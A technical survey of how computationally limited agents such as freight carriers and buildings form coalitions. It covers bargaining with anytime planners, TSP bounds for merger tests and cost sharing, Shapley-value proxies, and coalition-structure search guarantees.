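The 1993 centers all estimated costs in the same fixed way. In Larson and Sandholm's bargaining model, each agent chooses what to compute, and its choice affects its share of the gains. Two carriers have a fixed number of free computing steps before a deadline. They can spend each step on their own routes, the other carrier's routes or joint routes, and neither sees what the other is computing.

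At the deadline, one carrier proposes its joint plan and offers the other a payment. If the other accepts, the proposer keeps the rest of the plan's value. If the other refuses, each carrier uses the plan it has for its own deliveries, and the value of that plan is that carrier's *fallback*.

Larson and Sandholm look for equilibria, in which neither carrier can do better by changing its strategy alone. Their results depend on what the carriers know:

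| Proposer | Performance profiles | Deadline | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Certain | Known | The proposer works only on its own routes or only on the joint routes |
| Known | Certain | Uncertain | The proposer may divide its time between its own and the joint routes |
| Known | Uncertain | Known or uncertain | The proposer may switch among all three problems |
| Uncertain | Certain or uncertain | Known or uncertain | The carriers may have to choose at random |

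When the proposer is known, the other carrier's best strategy is always to spend all its computing time on its own routes and accept any payment that at least matches its fallback. It has no use for a joint plan of its own, because an agreement would use the proposer's. Time spent on any other problem can only lower its fallback, and with it the payment it can insist on.

Suppose the profiles are certain and each carrier has four steps of computation. Each carrier's own routes are worth 16 after two steps and 20 after four, and the joint routes are worth 42 after two steps and 50 after four. The proposer knows the other carrier will have a fallback of 20. If it works only on the joint routes, it can offer 20 and keep 30. If it divides its time equally between the joint routes and its own, it can keep only 22. It will use only one of the two plans, so any time spent on the other is wasted.

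If four steps produced joint routes worth only 38, the proposer would keep 18 from an agreement, so it would work on its own routes instead and get 20. Apart from ties, the carriers pool their deliveries exactly when the joint plan is worth more than the two separate plans combined. Even when they pool, the second carrier has spent all its computing time on routes that nobody will drive, because that work raises its payment.

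A proposer that is uncertain about its deadline has a reason to divide its time between problems. If the deadline might come after one step, and joint routes take three steps to become useful, the proposer may do better to compute a fallback first.

### Why a carrier might plan its rival's routes

With uncertain profiles, the proposer doesn't know how small a payment the other carrier will accept. If its joint plan is worth J and its fallback is F, its expected payoff from offering x is

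$$P_a(x)\,(J - x) + (1 - P_a(x))\,F,$$

where $P_a(x)$ is the probability that the other carrier accepts.

Suppose J is 40, F is 15, and the other carrier's fallback is equally likely to be 10 or 20. An offer of 20 is sure to succeed and leaves the proposer with 20. An offer of 10 succeeds half the time and leaves the proposer with 22.5 on average, so the proposer makes the low offer. The negotiation then fails half the time, even though the joint plan is worth 40 and the separate plans together are worth only 35.

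If the proposer knew the other carrier's fallback, it would always offer exactly that amount and earn 25 on average, which makes the information worth 2.5. The proposer should therefore plan some of the other carrier's routes if doing so reveals the fallback and reduces the value of its own plans by less than 2.5. In this case, knowing the fallback also prevents the failed negotiations.

Larson and Sandholm give an algorithm for the proposer's best strategy. It finds the best offer for every state the proposer could be in at the deadline, then works backwards to find the best problem to compute on at each earlier step. If the profiles are certain, the number of calculations grows only with the square of the number of steps, even if the deadline is uncertain. If the profiles are uncertain, the bound is exponential in that square. For five steps, it is about 4 × 10²² if every node in the three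 trees has two branches. The model ignores the computation the carriers would need to run this algorithm. They could run it in advance and reuse the result, but only if the trees were very small.

### When either carrier might propose

Larson and Sandholm state that some games with an uncertain proposer have no equilibrium unless the carriers randomise. The conditions in their proof can hold only as exact equalities, and in that case an equilibrium without randomising would exist. The claim is still correct, as a small example shows.

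Two carriers have two steps of computation each and are equally likely to propose. A carrier's own routes are worth 10 after one step and don't improve after that. Joint routes are worth 25 after one step and 30 after two. A carrier that spends no steps on its own routes has a fallback of 0.

If both carriers spend both steps on the joint routes, the proposer can offer nothing and keep 30, so each carrier expects 15. If one of them instead spent a step on its own routes, it would keep 25 when it proposed and get 10 when it didn't, for an average of 17.5.

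If both carriers divide their time, the proposer pays the other 10 and keeps 15, and each expects 12.5. Either carrier could raise its average to 15 by secretly spending both steps on the joint routes. It would keep 20 when it proposed, and when it didn't, the other carrier would still offer it 10, believing it had a fallback. If only one carrier divides its time, that carrier could likewise raise its average from 17.5 to 20 by secretly switching to the joint routes.

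For any fixed pair of choices, at least one carrier would do better by switching, so both must randomize. In one equilibrium, each carrier spends both steps on the joint routes a third of the time. A third of the negotiations then fail because the proposer offers nothing to a carrier that turns out to have a fallback, even though the worst joint plan is worth 25, more than the separate plans' combined value of 20.

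### Offers before the deadline

Larson and Sandholm's *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* lets two agents, such as the carriers, exchange offers while they compute, taking turns to propose after every step. In equilibrium, neither agent makes an offer before the deadline unless all the planners stop improving before then.

When a carrier makes an early offer, its rival's fallback will still improve with more computing, so the rival accepts only if the offer is at least as good as what it expects to have later. If the rival accepts, the proposer learns that it probably offered too much, and it has given up the chance to improve the joint plan. Both carriers therefore prefer to wait. If they have different, secret deadlines, they wait until the first one arrives.

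Whoever makes the offer at the earliest deadline can have more power than the carrier with more time to compute. The carriers lose nothing by waiting in this model because computation is free. If they paid for each step of computation, agreeing early would save money, but Larson and Sandholm leave that case to future research.

Random choices in many planners also make a rival's problem harder to study, because two runs on the same deliveries can produce different routes. In the paper, an agent can therefore *emulate* its rival's planner, trying different random choices to see what the rival might have found, but it can't use the results as its own plans.

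### A general model of costly computation

In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass consider games in general, not only bargaining. Each player chooses a program to play on their behalf, and the payoffs depend on both the programs' moves and the computation they use. In one example, a player is asked whether a large number is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. In standard game theory, the player should find the answer however large the number is, but in Halpern and Pass's model, the player should decline once finding it costs more than $1.

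A game can also have no equilibrium if computation reduces the players' payoffs. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose randomising takes more computation than always making the same move. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising and takes less computation, so neither player will randomise. But two fixed moves are never an equilibrium, because at least one player could switch to a winning move. The carriers with two steps each would also have no equilibrium if randomising reduced their payoffs at all.

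Halpern and Pass prove that, under a few technical conditions, an equilibrium exists if randomising takes no extra computation and the players choose from a finite set of basic programs. They assume that the players know how much computation each program takes, and they don't count the computation needed to work out which program is best. An agent with limited computing power may find choosing a program as hard as solving the original problem.

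When a single program controls a coalition in this model, a larger group can do worse than its parts would separately. An arrangement is stable against a group if no single program controlling that group would do better than letting its members act as they already do. This condition tests whether one group would deviate while everyone else acts individually. It doesn't cover how agents choose their partners or divide what they earn.

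### More than two agents

Two carriers have three planning problems to choose from, one for each possible coalition, and ten carriers have 1,023. In the two-agent model, a carrier that rejects an offer has to work alone, but if there is a third carrier, it might find another partner. The payment it can demand then depends on the value of the coalition it could form with that partner, which would take time to estimate.

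When performance is uncertain, Larson and Sandholm also assume that both carriers have the same profile trees and know that they do. They argue that this is roughly true of companies that have solved similar problems for years with published algorithms. The assumption is less plausible for companies with private software. The carriers also need each other's delivery data to plan the joint routes before they have agreed to anything, and competitors may withhold that data.

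Later work addresses some of these limits separately. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* predicts an algorithm's progress during the current run, which could help with a new coalition that has no past runs. *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2011) considers anytime algorithms whose work is spread over several agents.

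Auctions also involve more than two agents. In *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm study bidders who must compute or gather information to find out what they want. In what they call a *deliberation equilibrium*, each agent's strategy includes its decisions about what to compute. These bidders decide how much to learn about items for sale, whereas a carrier choosing among coalitions has to divide its computing time among overlapping groups. The value of time spent on one group depends on what its other members have computed and which other offers they have.

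## Bounds and cheap substitutes for a coalition's optimal solution

Ten carriers can form 45 pairs, and they would rarely have time to find the best joint routes for every pair. But two carriers can often decide whether to merge without knowing any exact cost. They only need to know that joint routes would cost less than separate ones, and rough figures may be enough to show that.

A *heuristic* is a fast method that finds a usable plan but not necessarily the best one. The best plan can't cost more than the one the heuristic finds, so the heuristic gives an upper bound on the true cost. A *relaxation* is an easier version of the problem with some constraints dropped. Every real plan is still possible in it, so its lowest cost is a lower bound on the true cost. A proxy has no such guarantee by itself. If a delivery company charges customers by their distance from the depot, some will pay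 too much and others too little, and the company can't tell which from the formula.

### Bounding the length of a delivery route

Let c(S) be the cost of coalition S's best plan, so that S's exact value is −c(S). For a single truck that starts and ends at a depot, c(S) is the length of the shortest tour through the stops in S. Assume the *triangle inequality*, which means that the direct trip between two places is never longer than a detour.

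Christofides and Serdyukov independently found the classic heuristic for this problem in the 1970s. It first connects the depot and all the stops with the shortest possible network of links. It then pairs up the places that have an odd number of links and joins each pair with an extra link, choosing the pairs that add the least total length. Every place now has an even number of links, so the truck can drive each link once and end at the depot. Finally, the truck skips any place it has already visited.

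The resulting tour is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Removing one leg from the shortest tour leaves a connected network, so the first network can't be longer than that tour. The shortest tour of only the odd places is also no longer than the full tour, and taking every other leg of it gives two ways to pair them up. The shorter of these pairings is at most half the length of the full tour.

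The standard lower bound on the length of the shortest tour is the *Held–Karp relaxation*. A tour uses two legs at each stop, and at least two legs connect any group of stops to the rest. The relaxation keeps these requirements but allows fractions of a leg, such as half of the leg from A to B. A computer can solve it in polynomial time. *On approximately fair cost allocation in Euclidean TSP games* (Faigle, Fekete and colleagues, 1998) cites proofs that the bound is at least two-thirds of the length of the Christofides tour.

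### Deciding a merger from bounds

Let L(S) and H(S) be a lower and an upper bound on c(S). If coalitions S and T merge, they save c(S) + c(T) − c(S ∪ T). Putting the least favorable bound in place of each cost gives the smallest possible saving, and the most favorable bounds give the largest:

$$L(S)+L(T)-H(S\cup T)\;\le\;\text{saving}\;\le\;H(S)+H(T)-L(S\cup T).$$

Coalitions S and T should merge if H(S ∪ T) < L(S) + L(T), because even the smallest possible saving is positive. They should stay apart if L(S ∪ T) > H(S) + H(T), because even the largest possible saving is negative. Otherwise, they need more computation to be sure.

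Suppose two carriers have the following bounds:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrier 1 | 49 | 52 |
| Carrier 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Both together | 90 | 99 |

The saving is between −2 and 12, so the test is inconclusive. This range is 14 wide, which is the sum of the three gaps between the bounds (3, 2 and 9). The joint problem has the widest gap, so the carriers would probably do best to work on that one first, if the extra computation is worthwhile. Finding joint routes that cost 95 would be enough to justify the merger, since the separate routes cost at least 97.

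If merged carriers can keep their old routes, the test can rule out a merger only when merging has a cost of its own. For example, if legal fees were 15, these carriers could reject the merger without further planning, because it could save at most 12.

Comparing only the upper bounds, which are the costs of routes the carriers actually have, can make merging look better than it is. The separate routes cost 102 in total and the joint routes cost 99, a saving of 3, but the best separate routes might cost only 97. In that case, the carriers would save more by improving their separate routes than by switching to the joint ones. The test avoids this mistake by comparing the joint routes with the lowest cost the carriers could possibly achieve on their own. However, it doesn't show that they have chosen the best partners. Carrier 1 might save more with a third carrier, and it would need bounds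 for that pair too to find out.

The heuristic's worst-case guarantee is too weak to be much use here. If the joint tour were 1.5 times the optimal length and the lower bounds for the separate tours were two-thirds of their optimal lengths, the test would detect only savings above 56%. But merging the tours of two trucks from the same depot can save at most 50%, because the joint tour is at least as long as the longer separate tour.

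Typical bounds are much closer to the optimum. Faigle and colleagues cite numerical estimates that the relaxation is about 1.3% below the shortest tour when many stops are placed at random in a square. If the joint routes are also within 1% of the best, the test would confirm any saving above about 2.3%.

### Setting payments with a relaxation

A relaxation can also help agents divide a cost. Suppose three agents need a service, and each pair has a possible facility that would serve both at a cost of 1. A single agent or a pair then needs one facility and pays 1, while all three need two facilities and pay 2.

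The core of this game is empty. Each pair will pay at most 1 in total, since it could open a facility for itself. Adding the limits for the three pairs gives 3 and counts every agent twice, so together the agents will pay at most 1.5, but the facilities cost 2.

The relaxation allows fractions of a facility. Opening half of each of the three facilities costs 1.5, and every agent gets half of its service from each of two places. Like every linear program, this one has a *dual*, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual sets the payments:

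$$\max\; x_1+x_2+x_3 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+x_2\le 1,\;\; x_1+x_3\le 1,\;\; x_2+x_3\le 1,\;\; x_i\ge 0.$$

Its solution charges each agent 0.5. No group has a reason to leave, because its members pay no more in total than the cost of any facilities they could open for themselves. Showing this doesn't require calculating c(S) for any group, which makes the method attractive when there are many coalitions and c(S) is hard to compute.

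The payments bring in only 1.5, or 75% of the cost. An outsider could pay the remaining 0.5. Otherwise, each agent has to pay 2/3, so every pair pays 1.33 for a service it could provide for itself for 1. This division is not in the core, but it is in an *ε-core*, the set of divisions under which no group could gain more than a small amount ε by leaving. Faigle and colleagues measure ε as a proportion of the group's cost, so a group may pay up to (1 + ε)c(S). In the facility example, the smallest ε that allows the payments to cover the full cost is 1/3.

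### Dividing the cost of a tour

Faigle and colleagues apply this approach to customers who share the cost of one truck's tour. They credit Kuipers with proving that up to five customers can always divide the cost in a way that no group would reject, and they show that this is not always possible with six.

In their example, three customers are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at a distance of 1 from a depot at the center. Three more are on the straight lines from the depot to the corners, one on each line. If these inner customers are 0.2 from the depot, the shortest tour of all six has a length of 5.65. A tour of 3.73 serves the four customers on any two lines, so those four will pay at most 3.73. Adding this limit for all three pairs of lines counts each customer twice, so the six will pay at most half the sum, which is 5.60. The core is empty because this total falls short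 of the full cost, although by less than 1%.

Faigle and colleagues set payments by drawing *moats*, strips of constant width that separate some of the customers from the depot. Moats may not overlap or contain customers. A tour has to cross each moat at least twice, out and back, so twice the total width of the moats is a lower bound on the tour's length. Maximizing that width is the dual of the Held–Karp relaxation, so the best set of moats gives exactly the Held–Karp bound.

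The customers beyond each moat then pay for crossing it twice, dividing that amount among themselves in any way. If a group of customers hired its own truck, it would have to cross every moat the group helps pay for, so the group never pays more than its own tour would cost.

These payments usually don't cover the whole tour, so the last step raises them all by the same percentage. If the tour costs 100 and the moat payments total 98, every payment rises by about 2%, and no group pays more than about 2% above what it would pay on its own. The customers can calculate this percentage for their own tour. The limit holds even if a heuristic found the tour, provided they compare each group's payment with its exact cost.

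In the worst case, the tour is 1.5 times the Held–Karp bound and a group may pay 50% too much. Many researchers expect the true limit to be 4/3, which would reduce the overcharge to a third. No payment rule can guarantee an overcharge below a third. Faigle and colleagues prove this by placing many customers close together in three tall columns of height h, with very little space between the columns. A truck can serve any two columns for about 2h by going up one and down the other. To serve all three, it has to go up and down twice, which costs about 4h. If no pair of columns pays more than its own cost of about 2h, all three together pay at most about 3h, or 75% of the total cost, the same proportion as in the facility example.

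A much smaller ε is enough when customers are placed at random. Faigle and Kern, in *On some approximately balanced combinatorial cooperative games*, found that an ε of about 0.06 is almost always enough. The later estimate of the gap between the relaxation and the shortest tour lowers this to about 0.013 when the number of customers is large.

The relaxation can also overcharge some groups unnecessarily. In a variant of the six-customer example, the moat payments total less than the cost of the tour. Raising them to cover that cost makes some groups pay more than they would on their own, even though there is a way to divide the full cost that no group would reject.

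### How far the worst-case bounds have improved

The guarantee of 50% has hardly changed since 1998. Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan were the first to bring the ratio for general distances below 1.5, by slightly more than $10^{-36}$. According to *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (2026), Gurvits, Klein and Leake have since increased the gap to about $10^{-34}$. For customers who share a tour, this lowers the largest possible overcharge by about $10^{-32}$ percentage points.

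Nobody thinks this is the best possible ratio. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that Klein expects the best to be 4/3. That conjecture was still open in November 2026, even for *graphic* instances, in which the distance between two places is the number of links between them in a network. Benoit and Boyd have confirmed it by computer for every instance with up to ten places, including the depot, so the overcharge is at most a third for groups of up to nine customers.

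Researchers have also made progress on special cases. In *half-integral* instances, the best solution of the relaxation uses each leg fully, by half or not at all. Some researchers think these instances include the worst ones, and *TSP integrality gap via 2-edge-connected multisubgraph problem under coincident IP optima* (2025) cites a limit of 1.4983 for them. In *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (2026), Jin, Klein and Williamson study a narrower class for which they had already proved the limit of 4/3. They show that the algorithm behind the general improvement finds tours within a factor of 10/7, or about 1.43, of the optimum on that class.

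Much less is known when distances depend on the direction of travel, as in a city with one-way streets. *The Cloven Traveling Salesman* (2025) reports that the proven limit on the gap has fallen from 22 to 17, while the worst known examples approach 2. A guarantee that no group will pay more than 17 times its own cost is too weak to use in a negotiation, so customers in such a city would have to calculate the gap for their own tour.

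### Proxies for the Shapley value of a delivery

The moat payments protect groups from large overcharges, but a company may instead want each customer to pay its Shapley value. For *A Study of Proxies for Shapley Allocations of Transport Costs*, Aziz, Cahan and colleagues (2016) worked with a consumer goods company that supplies nearly 20,000 places a week in Australia and New Zealand. The company has 600 trucks and its routes may change daily, so it needs each route's figures within minutes.

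Aziz and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate these Shapley values within any constant factor unless P = NP. Their proof relies on direct trips so long that a detour would be shorter, so it doesn't rule out a good approximation on ordinary roads. In practice, they could calculate exact Shapley values only for routes with up to about ten customers.

For larger routes, the Shapley value was estimated from 300,000 random joining orders, with every routing problem solved exactly. On a square with sides of 100, this gives each customer's cost to within 0.75 with a probability of at least 99.5%. The calculation took about 75 minutes for 20 customers and more than 25 hours for 30.

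They compared these estimates with six proxies, scaling each one so that the customers' shares added up to the whole cost of the route. The tests covered 1,070 random games for each number of customers from 4 to 20, and 119 games from real routes in Auckland, Canberra and Sydney. Of the real games, 71 had 10 customers and 48 had 20. The results for 20 customers were as follows, with errors in percentage points of the route's total cost:

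| Proxy | What determines a customer's share | Time | Average largest error, random routes | Average largest error, real routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depot distance | Distance from the depot | Up to 1 second | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Shortcut distance | Distance saved by skipping the customer on the current route | About 10 seconds | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| Re-routed margin | Cost saved by dropping the customer and finding a new best route | About 25 seconds | 12.0 | 22.9 |
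| Moat packing | An equal share of each moat the truck must cross to reach the customer | Up to 5 seconds | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| Christofides | Marginal cost over random orders, using heuristic routes | About 42 minutes | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Blend | A weighted sum of the depot and moat shares | Up to 5 seconds | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The blend is 0.579 times the depot share plus 0.318 times the moat share plus 0.009. Aziz and colleagues fitted these weights to the random games and recommend the blend as the best overall choice. It also did well on real routes not used in the fitting, but depot distance alone had slightly smaller errors there, with both 10 and 20 customers. With 10 customers, the average largest error was 8.4 points for depot distance and 9.6 for the blend.

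When Aziz and colleagues describe an error of 0.05 as 5% of the true cost, that cost is for the whole route, so the error can be large relative to one customer's share. If a route with 20 customers costs $1,000, the average customer should pay $50. With the blend, the customer with the largest error would typically pay about $41 too much or too little.

The paper also reports root mean squared errors, but these are higher than the largest errors, which is impossible under its definition. The six proxies did not include an equal split, which would have been a useful comparison because the Shapley shares on the real routes were often close to equal.

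Some companies only want to know which customer costs the most to serve. The re-routed margin was the best of the six at this task. On real routes with 20 customers, it identified that customer 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the blend and 60% for depot distance. However, it is a poor basis for a bill, since its errors in the customers' shares were more than five times the blend's.

The Christofides proxy was the most accurate on random routes, but its error more than doubled on real ones. A guarantee on the length of a tour gives only a loose bound on a marginal cost, which is the difference between two lengths. If a tour's length is between 95 and 98 without a customer and between 99 and 102 with the customer, the marginal cost could be anything from 1 to 7.

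A proxy can be far from the Shapley value even for simple arrangements of customers. Suppose 19 customers are at the same place and a twentieth is equally far from the depot in the opposite direction. The lone customer's Shapley value is half the total cost, because serving it always requires a separate trip, but its share based on depot distance is only 5%. The shortcut distance fails when there are just two customers on one road and the second is twice as far from the depot as the first. Skipping the nearer customer saves no distance, so its share is zero, but its Shapley value is a quarter of the cost. Aziz and colleagues don't expect real routes to look like these, which is why they rely on experiments. A company with an unusual delivery area would need to run its own experiments.

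### Merging buildings from their planned trades

*Coalition Formation with Limited Information Sharing for Local Energy Management* (Rickard, Falugi and Kerrigan, 2026) uses an upper bound to decide which buildings should share electricity. Each building has a battery and may generate some of its own power. It buys electricity from the grid and sells its surplus back at a lower price. Buildings in a coalition can also trade with one another.

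Their method builds on an earlier one that starts with every building on its own and calculates the saving from merging each pair of coalitions. It accepts the most profitable merger, then the next most profitable one that doesn't involve a coalition already merged in that round, and so on. It repeats this with the new coalitions until no merger saves money. Calculating each saving requires solving the pair's joint problem with all of its data on consumption, generation and storage, which can reveal how people in the buildings live.

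Rickard and colleagues replace the joint cost with an upper bound that requires only the coalitions' planned trades with the grid. Let $Q_j(t)$ be the amount that coalition j plans to buy at time t, with a negative number for a sale. If one coalition plans to buy while another plans to sell, they can trade the smaller of the two amounts directly and leave everything else unchanged. This saves

$$\sum_{t:\,Q_j(t)Q_k(t)<0}\bigl(P^{\text{buy}}(t)-P^{\text{sell}}(t)\bigr)\min\{|Q_j(t)|,\,|Q_k(t)|\}.$$

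For example, suppose one building plans to sell 3 kilowatt-hours at noon and another plans to buy 2, when the grid charges €0.30 per kilowatt-hour and pays €0.10. Trading 2 kilowatt-hours directly saves them €0.40 together. The buildings could carry out this plan, so their best joint plan saves at least €0.40.

The method merges two coalitions only if this saving is positive. This is the first half of the merger test, but it uses the separate coalitions' exact costs instead of lower bounds. Every merger reduces the total cost, so the final total is never higher than if all the buildings had stayed separate. Each merger also leaves fewer coalitions, so the method must eventually stop.

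The guarantee assumes that a coalition can calculate its own cost exactly once it has formed, which is realistic here because the coalition's problem is a linear program. It also assumes that trading within a coalition is free, with no transmission charge, and that the grid always charges more for electricity than it pays.

The guarantee applies only to the total cost. In the model, buildings in a coalition give each other electricity for free, so in the example the buyer saves €0.60 and the seller loses the €0.20 it would have received from the grid. The seller has no reason to join unless the buyer pays it at least €0.20, and the paper doesn't cover such payments.

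Rickard and colleagues tested the method on real data from up to 70 buildings. In the first two tests below, the buildings planned a whole day at once, in coalitions of up to seven. In the third, they formed new coalitions of up to six at every time step, looking two hours ahead. The figures are average costs per building in euros:

| Method | 8 buildings, one plan | 70 buildings, one plan | 10 buildings, repeated planning |
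| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every building alone | 454 | 239 | 496 |
| Upper bound from planned trades | 430 | 232 | 489 |
| Earlier method with full data | 431 | 157 | 478 |
| All buildings planned together | 430 | 101 | 475 |

With 8 buildings, using the bound led to the best possible result. With 70, it saved only €7 per building, while the earlier method saved €82. The limit on coalition size may partly explain why the bound did worse with 70 buildings. Seven of the 8 buildings could join a single coalition, so the ranking of mergers hardly mattered, but with 70 the method had to match each building with the right few others.

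The bound also leaves out any saving that requires a new battery plan. If one building has a surplus at noon and another needs power in the evening, the second building's battery could store the surplus until then. But their planned trades are at different times, so the formula gives a saving of zero and the buildings don't merge.

In the test with repeated planning, the method achieved a third of the saving possible with all ten buildings planned together. It took 68 minutes, compared with almost 18 hours for the earlier method. Planning all ten buildings together took about 14 hours, so the earlier method was slower than solving the whole problem and gave a slightly worse result.

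For repeated planning, Rickard and colleagues add a safeguard that dissolves a coalition for the current time step if it would cost more at that step than its members would separately. They conclude that the total over the day can't exceed the cost of staying separate, provided the buildings know their current consumption and generation. But the proof adds up comparisons for individual steps and doesn't seem to account for the batteries. A coalition could save money now by draining them and leave its members with higher costs later, even if it passed the test at every step.

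Buildings could narrow the gap between the bound and the true joint cost by sharing more data, such as how much room their batteries have. Rickard and colleagues present this as a choice between privacy and savings. They tested only the bound from planned trades, however, so nobody yet knows how much more data the 70 buildings would have to share to recover most of the missing €75.

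## Choosing which coalitions to value and sharing the work

Even quick estimates take too long if agents need one for every possible coalition. They can leave some coalitions out, at the risk of missing the best one, or divide the valuations among themselves. Dividing the valuations leaves no coalition out, but n agents can finish at most n times as fast as one.

### Limiting the size of coalitions

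In the 1990s, Shehory and Kraus proposed that agents consider only coalitions up to a fixed size. With 20 agents and a limit of four members, this reduces the number of coalitions from 1,048,575 to 6,195. At one second per valuation, the work takes less than two hours instead of 12 days. For a fixed limit, the number of coalitions grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of agents, but it can still be large. A hundred agents can form about 4.1 million coalitions of up to four members.

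The agents then form coalitions with a *greedy* procedure, which makes the best immediate choice at each step and never revises it. They choose the coalition with the lowest cost per member, rule out every other coalition that contains any of those members, and repeat until no agents are left.

Suppose four carriers have one customer each, at kilometers 0, 3, 5 and 8 of a ring road. Every customer is 5 km from the depot. A truck drives 10 km to serve one customer, or 10 km plus the distance along the ring road to serve several. The carriers allow coalitions of at most two carriers.

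| Coalition structure | Total distance |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone alone | 40 km |
| Greedy choice: 2 with 3, then 1 with 4 | 12 + 18 = 30 km |
| Best pairs: 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 13 + 13 = 26 km |
| All four together, which the limit rules out | 18 km |

The greedy procedure starts with carriers 2 and 3 because they are the closest together. That leaves carriers 1 and 4, whose customers are the farthest apart.

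If dropping a member never makes a coalition's plan more expensive, the greedy total is at most

$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1k$$

times the cost of the best structure within the size limit. To see why, take a coalition S from that best structure. When j of its members are still unassigned, those j could form a coalition of their own for at most c(S). The greedy procedure therefore pays at most c(S)/j per member at that step. As the members of S leave one by one or in groups, their shares add up to at most c(S) times the sum above.

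The factor is 1.5 for pairs and about 2.08 for a limit of four. *An algorithm for distributing coalitional value calculations among cooperating agents* (Rahwan and Jennings, 2007) describes it as logarithmic, since the sum grows like the logarithm of k. The guarantee is weak for carriers who care about savings, because in the example it would allow a total of 39 km, only 1 km less than if nobody cooperated.

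The bound also compares the result only with structures that respect the limit. The greedy total of 30 km is 1.67 times the 18 km that all four carriers would need together. The best structure within the limit can be arbitrarily far from the true optimum, as Sandholm, Larson and colleagues point out in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, the 1998 version of their 1999 paper. For example, if a job pays nothing to groups of fewer than five agents, every coalition within a limit of four is worthless.

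The worst case is milder for delivery costs. With a limit of four carriers per group, twenty carriers can split into five groups. No group's routes cost more than the routes for all twenty, so the limit can raise the total cost to at most five times the optimum.

### The smallest search with a guarantee

Suppose coalitions can be any size and the agents know nothing in advance about coalition values except that none is negative. The agents examine some coalition structures and choose the best one they find. The search guarantees a factor f if the best possible structure is never worth more than f times the one they choose.

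Since an unseen coalition could be worth any amount, the search must include every coalition at least once. Sandholm and colleagues arrange the coalition structures in levels by the number of coalitions they contain. The grand coalition is at the bottom, on level 1, and the structure in which each of the n agents is alone is at the top, on level n.

The bottom two levels are enough. Every coalition except the grand coalition appears on level 2, next to the coalition of all the other agents. There are $2^n-2$ such coalitions and two in each structure, so the two levels contain

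$$1+\frac{2^n-2}{2}=2^{n-1}$$

structures. Searching them guarantees a factor of n. The best structure has at most n coalitions, and none is worth more than the most valuable coalition of all. The search has seen that coalition in some structure, which is worth at least as much. The factor can't be lower in general. If each agent alone is worth 1 and every larger coalition is worth 0, the best structure is worth n, but no structure on the bottom two levels is worth more than 1 when there are three or more agents.

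No search of fewer than $2^{n-1}$ coalition structures can guarantee any factor. There are $2^{n-1}$ coalitions that include agent 1, and each structure contains exactly one of them, so a smaller search must miss at least one.

No other search of the same size works either. With exactly $2^{n-1}$ structures, each coalition that includes agent 1 must appear exactly once. The same holds for every other agent, so all $2^n-1$ coalitions appear exactly once. The grand coalition takes up one structure, which leaves $2^n-2$ coalitions for the other $2^{n-1}-1$ structures. Each of those structures has at least two coalitions, so each must have exactly two.

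With 20 agents, the bottom two levels contain 524,288 structures, about one in 100 million, but these include all 1,048,575 coalitions. Carriers that need to solve a routing problem for each coalition would still have to solve every one. The search only saves them from adding up the values of the remaining structures.

Agents can skip valuations and keep a guarantee only if they know something about the values in advance. In a superadditive game, they can form the grand coalition without valuing anything. If they know only that adding members never lowers a coalition's value, no coalition is worth more than the grand coalition, and valuing that one coalition guarantees a factor of n. A relaxation can also help, because it puts an upper bound on the value of a coalition the agents haven't valued. Predictions based on coalitions the agents have already tried would need a similar assumption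 to support a guarantee.

### Lowering the factor with more search

After the bottom two levels, Sandholm and colleagues' algorithm jumps to the top and works down. The factor then falls quickly at first. For ten agents, their formula gives the following:

| Structures examined so far | Number | Guaranteed factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One or two coalitions | 512 | 10 |
| Also ten coalitions (everyone alone) | 513 | 5 |
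| Also nine coalitions | 558 | 5 |
| Also eight coalitions | 1,308 | 3 |
| Also seven coalitions | 7,188 | 3 |
| Also six coalitions | 30,015 | 2 |
| Also five and four coalitions | 106,645 | 2 |
| Also three coalitions (every structure) | 115,975 | 1 |

A single extra structure halves the factor because it contains every single-agent coalition. The worst case is now five pairs worth 1 each, with no two of them together in any structure the search has covered. After level 8, the worst case is three trios worth 1 each and one agent left over. Two trios and four single agents make six coalitions, so the search doesn't reach a structure with two of the trios until level 6.

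When carriers measure a coalition's value as the saving over working alone, a single agent is worth 0. At most five coalitions in any structure can therefore have a nonzero value, which gives a factor of 5 from the start.

The order of the search matters. If the agents continued upwards from the bottom two levels, they would have to examine 9,842 structures before the factor could be as low as 5. If they started with everyone alone and only merged coalitions, they would have no guarantee until they reached the grand coalition, which comes last. Sandholm and colleagues conclude that negotiators should start with the grand coalition and consider splitting it in two, although starting with everyone separate may seem more natural. According to Rahwan and Jennings, Dang and Jennings later reached the same factors with a significantly smaller search by examining only some of the structures on the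 remaining levels.

These factors assume that the recorded values are correct and that the agents don't use individual coalition values to direct the search. After searching the first 512 structures, however, ten agents can know the value of every coalition. They can then find the best structure much faster than by searching level by level, so the bigger problem is getting the values.

### Dividing the valuations

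Each coalition's value can be calculated independently, so agents can work on different coalitions at the same time. The difficulty is dividing the work quickly and without duplicating calculations.

In Shehory and Kraus's procedure, each agent lists the coalitions it belongs to, contacts another agent, and commits to valuing some of the coalitions they share. The other agent removes these from its list, and the first agent then contacts someone else. The remaining members of those coalitions may not hear about the commitment, so they may value the same coalitions again.

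Rahwan and Jennings's method lets agents divide up the coalitions without negotiating. All the agents list the coalitions of each size in the same order and split the list into equal blocks, one per agent. The first agent takes the first block, the second takes the second, and so on. If any coalitions are left over, the agents take one each in rotation, and the rotation continues with the leftovers of the next size. With six agents there are 20 trios, so each agent values three and two of them value a fourth.

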